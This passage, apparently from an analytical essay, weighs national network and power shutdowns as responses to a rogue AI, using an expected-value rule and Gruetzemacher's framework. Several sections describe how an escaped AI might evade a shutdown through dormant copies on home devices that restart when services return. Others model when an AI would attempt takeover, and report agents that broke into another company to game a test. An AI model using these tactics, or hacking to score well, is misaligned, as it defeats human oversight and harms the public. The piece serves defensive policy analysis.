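| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, joint action by several countries | Emergency orders from regulators, division of national networks, limits on compute |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and factories | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, separation of infrastructure across borders |

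For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings pass a safe limit. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also describes, works similarly for individual jobs.

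An adversary would exploit a quick reset, so Gruetzemacher recommends responding with deliberate escalation. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, in which planners arrange possible actions on a ladder from mild to severe. More senior officials authorise each successive step, which stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm could be catastrophic. The exception is when people can no longer carry out a shutdown themselves or responders can't reach whoever is in charge. This exception has a serious weakness, because a hostile government could set off the shutdown by cutting officials' phone lines.

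The best time for Class 1 measures is what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has just escaped but hasn't yet set itself up in several places. Responders can still identify the machines it needs. A swarm of weaker copies on home computers is harder to stop, because Class 1 measures work only on infrastructure the authorities can control.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, so it doesn't explain how responders would tell an adversarial incident from an accidental one. OpenAI's July agents would have been hard to classify because they deliberately worked together to break into another company, but they were trying to score well on a test, not to escape human control.

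Gruetzemacher also proposes that a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measures would do. This rule works badly if responders count only the damage so far. Suppose an AI's death toll starts at one and doubles every day. It reaches 50,000 after about 16 days and a million four days later. A government that waited for 50,000 deaths before beginning a 16-day response would be far too late, so it has to compare the harm from a shutdown with the harm it expects from the AI.

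### A rule for deciding

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, and *d* the amount by which a shutdown would reduce the chance of catastrophe if it is. Let *L* be the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and *C* the number the shutdown would kill. On average, the shutdown prevents *p* × *d* × *L* deaths, so it does more good than harm if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose *C* is 50,000, roughly the number of people a two-week blackout would kill in a country of 340 million at the daily death rate of New York's 2003 blackout. This figure leaves out illness and lost income, and it could be much too low if hospitals ran out of fuel and medicine. For the shutdown to do more good than harm, *p* × *d* must exceed *C* / *L*, which is 5 per cent if a catastrophe would kill one million people and about 0.0006 per cent if it would kill all eight billion people alive.

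The table shows how sure a government would have to be that the alarm was real.

| How much the shutdown lowers the chance of catastrophe (*d*) | *p* needed to save one million | *p* needed to save eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 10% | 0.001% |
| 10 points | 50% | 0.006% |
| 5 points | 100% | 0.01% |
| 1 point | Not justified even at 100% | 0.06% |

The middle column is a reasonable guide. If a shutdown is likely to work, a government should order one even when the alarm is fairly uncertain. If a shutdown would leave so many copies of the AI running that *d* is below 5 points, it isn't worth 50,000 lives, even when everyone agrees that the AI is real.

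Using the figures in the last column, a one in 80,000 chance that the alarm was real would justify shutting down a country, provided that the shutdown halved a certain risk of extinction. Anyone who also counts future generations would act on an even smaller chance.

### Why the eight-billion figure is a poor guide

A government that ordered a shutdown whenever *p* × *d* reached 0.0006 per cent would order about 160,000 shutdowns for each catastrophe it prevented. If each shutdown killed 50,000 people, together they would kill eight billion, which is as many as the policy would save, because the threshold is the point at which the two are equal. Nobody could follow such a policy. People would stop obeying after the first few false alarms, and a country that hadn't restocked its food and medicine would lose more people each time.

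Even one false alarm every three years would kill about 17,000 people a year on average, and many incidents could set one off. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes security incidents involving AI from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which the companies disclosed within weeks of one another. In Meta's case, a model hacked another organisation's system after a testing company set up the test incorrectly. None of these incidents called for a national shutdown, but an official who took *L* to be eight billion could have argued for one each time.

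Nobody can estimate such small probabilities, either. An expert may be able to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 50 per cent one, but has no evidence for distinguishing one in 100,000 from one in ten million. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which somebody can win any argument by promising or threatening something large enough to outweigh its tiny probability.

The rule also compares a shutdown only with doing nothing, although a less harmful measure might work almost as well. Suppose *p* is 50 per cent and a catastrophe would kill a million people. Isolating the suspect data centres would lower the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points and kill 100 people, while a national shutdown would lower it by 35 points and kill 50,000.

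| Measure | Deaths prevented on average | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating suspect data centres | 150,000 | 100 | 149,900 |
| National shutdown | 175,000 | 50,000 | 125,000 |

The national shutdown easily passes the test, since *p* × *d* is 17.5 per cent, but isolating the data centres is still the better choice. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercise turned to that measure before they knew who was attacking them.

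Another alternative is to wait for more evidence. The harm from waiting depends on how far the AI has spread. If copies double every two hours, a six-hour wait early on leaves eight times as many copies to find, but the same wait adds few once the AI is already running on the suitable machines. This is a reason to act quickly on weak evidence while a narrow measure could still work, and to require much stronger evidence for a national shutdown.

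If *L* is eight billion, though, the comparison with less harmful measures comes out differently. The extra five points in the example would save 200 million people on average, far more than the 50,000 who would die. *C* then hardly affects the result, and the decision depends on whether a shutdown would lower the chance of catastrophe at all.

### How a shutdown could make things worse

Vermeer warns that a nuclear pulse might cripple people more than the AI. Switching systems off is easier to reverse than destroying them, but it could also harm the responders more than the AI, which would make *d* negative.

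Defenders also increasingly depend on AI. Hugging Face wrote that it had detected and analysed the July attack "largely with AI of our own". Vermeer thinks that a program built to hunt a rogue AI might have a big advantage, because a government could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Shutting down the data centres would remove that advantage and leave any copies of the rogue AI on private machines running.

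Responders need to talk to one another, and a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal could cut off their phones while an AI kept running on a data centre's generators.

A shutdown would also show the AI that people had found it. If the AI had been waiting, it might then use whatever it had kept in reserve, such as stolen passwords for a water company. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the country's networks go down might suspect that an attack was coming, and the country would find it harder to explain the shutdown with its own communications off.

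Suppose officials see a 60 per cent chance that a shutdown would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance that it would raise the risk by 20. On average, the shutdown would raise the risk by 2 points. If *p* is 10 per cent and *L* is eight billion, that means an average of 16 million deaths on top of the 50,000. When *d* is negative, a larger *L* weakens the case for a shutdown, so the size of the catastrophe isn't enough to decide whether to shut down.

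Whether *d* is positive depends on whether the AI or the responders need the service more. A large model can't run without AI chips, while responders can probably do without most of them for a week, apart from those running their own defences. Responders need phone networks more than the AI does, because searching a whole country without phones would be very difficult, while a copy of the AI with its own weights can keep computing without a connection. A government could exempt its responders from a network shutdown, as Iran exempted approved users, but the AI might then use the same connections.

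### Copies that wait for service to return

A shutdown can appear to have worked because nothing is running. In an example from Gruetzemacher, an AI expects a shutdown and splits its weights among many people's phones and home computers. It leaves behind a small program that has the login details for those devices and monitors the news. When the program finds reports that services are returning, it restarts the AI. The revived AI would run slowly, but it would know how people responded the first time.

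That plan would take a lot of preparation. The AI would need thousands of stolen logins, and it would lose pieces of itself whenever someone replaced a phone or wiped a disk. Simpler methods seem more likely. A 15-gigabyte model fits on one home computer and could start automatically when the machine does. Infected computers in Egypt resumed their activity after the 2011 shutdown without any such planning. If the AI is a model that anyone can download, no copy has to survive, because somebody can download the weights again and repeat the original instructions.

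The AI could recover from very few surviving copies. If a shutdown removes all but one in 1,000 copies, the survivors need ten doublings to recover, which takes 20 hours if they double every two hours. A two-week blackout would then have delayed the AI by about 15 days and killed perhaps 50,000 people.

### Using the time

Delaying a rogue AI is worthwhile only if people use the time to change the outcome. In the 18 months that the Dutch flood held off the French, the defenders rebuilt their army and found allies. People fighting an AI would have to close the routes it used to spread, find its copies and restart services without letting it spread again.

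Closing the routes the AI uses to get in may achieve the most. If repairs cut the AI's success rate from 33 to 6 per cent, ten doublings would take about four days instead of 20 hours. Responders need to know how the AI got in, so they should save evidence before they wipe machines. OpenAI kept a copy of the stored data when it took its compromised service offline on 5 July. Its agents soon escaped again through a different flaw, so responders also have to look for routes the AI hasn't used yet.

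Finding the AI's copies is a much bigger job. If 10,000 technicians each checked 20 machines a day, they would need five days to check a million machines and about four years to check 300 million. Software could check them far faster, but most software reaches people's computers through the internet.

Checking a sample of machines is quicker than checking them all, but it can't prove that the AI has gone. If technicians check 3,000 machines at random and find no copies, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 machines has a copy. Among a million machines, that still allows for almost 1,000 copies. To be equally confident that fewer than ten remain, they would have to check about 260,000 machines, and every check would have to be able to find a hidden copy.

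Responders would therefore probably have to restart while some copies remained. Gruetzemacher suggests a "safe mode" in which data centres run only the checks needed to confirm they are clean. A government could also restore electricity while keeping networks off, which would get water pumps and refrigerators working without letting copies reach new machines. If the government had cut only the power, it would have to disconnect the networks before turning the power back on.

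If dormant copies of the AI are watching for signs that service has returned, responders could try to trick them into starting up. They could reconnect a small group of machines on an isolated network, feed them false news that the emergency is over, and see what starts running. A careful AI might wait longer than the responders could, but this might catch a simpler one.

### Whether preparation would change the balance

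Gruetzemacher argues that governments can improve these odds by making societies more resilient. Stocks of food and medicine, backup power and workable plans to keep government running would reduce the harm from a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one when it was needed. An AI that knew this would have more reason to doubt that it could take over.

If preparation reduced *C* from 50,000 deaths to 5,000, the value of *p* × *d* needed to justify a shutdown that could save a million people would fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Preparation could also raise *d*. Radios that work without the public network, paper records and manual controls would let responders keep searching during a shutdown, which might determine whether the shutdown helps or backfires.

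Most of these preparations would also help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks, so the case for them doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. Gruetzemacher calls them politically tractable, but notes that no country has acted on existing research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Governments apparently find it hard to pay for such preparations even when nobody opposes them.

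Some kinds of resilience would also help the AI. Generators at data centres keep hospital records available, but they also keep rented chips running. Home batteries power gaming computers as well as oxygen machines. The safest investments are in things that people need and an AI doesn't, such as clean water, food, insulin and dialysis. Governments would also be tempted to order shutdowns more often if each one did less harm. If *C* fell to a tenth of its old value but shutdowns became ten times as common, just as many people would die.

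Gruetzemacher's second, more ambitious kind of resilience would keep containment possible however capable the AI became. Robots would stop working unless they regularly received permission from systems under human control, and power stations would have physical shutdown controls that no software could override. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also work against one that obeyed a criminal or a hostile state. That is a strong reason to try, but the defences would have to cover every route to disaster, and Gruetzemacher admits it is unclear which organisations could manage the task.

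### Whether the threat would deter an AI

The argument about deterrence is weaker. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, failure at 0, and staying under human control at some number *s* between them. If its chance of success is *q*, trying is worth *q* on average, so the AI does better by trying whenever *q* is greater than *s*. Resilience and a credible threat of shutdown both lower *q*, but they deter the AI only if *q* ends up below *s*, which is what the AI loses if it tries and fails.

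The AI may have very little to lose. If its developer is about to replace it with a model that has different goals, *s* is close to zero and even a slim chance of success is worth taking. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* considers kill switches as a form of leverage, but its scenario illustrates this difficulty. A model decides not to risk designing a successor that might not share its goals, and flees to secure its survival. The threat of a shutdown would work better on an AI that expected to do reasonably well under human control.

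Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that a capable AI would hide its plans. If so, a credible threat of shutdown would give it another reason to wait. People could use that time to improve their defences or replace the model, but waiting would also make the AI harder to detect, and a shutdown is already most likely to fail when detection comes late.

Deterrence would have no effect on an accidental incident, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, because no AI would be planning to take over. It probably wouldn't have affected OpenAI's July agents either, since they were pursuing test scores.

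For the threat of a shutdown to deter an AI, the AI would also have to believe it. Officials who hesitate to switch off one company's model are unlikely to convince an AI that they would black out a country. Public rehearsals might convince it, but they would also reveal which machines a shutdown would miss. A government could announce that it had stocked food and trained its engineers while keeping the order of disconnections secret, although an AI with access to the government's messages might learn the order too.
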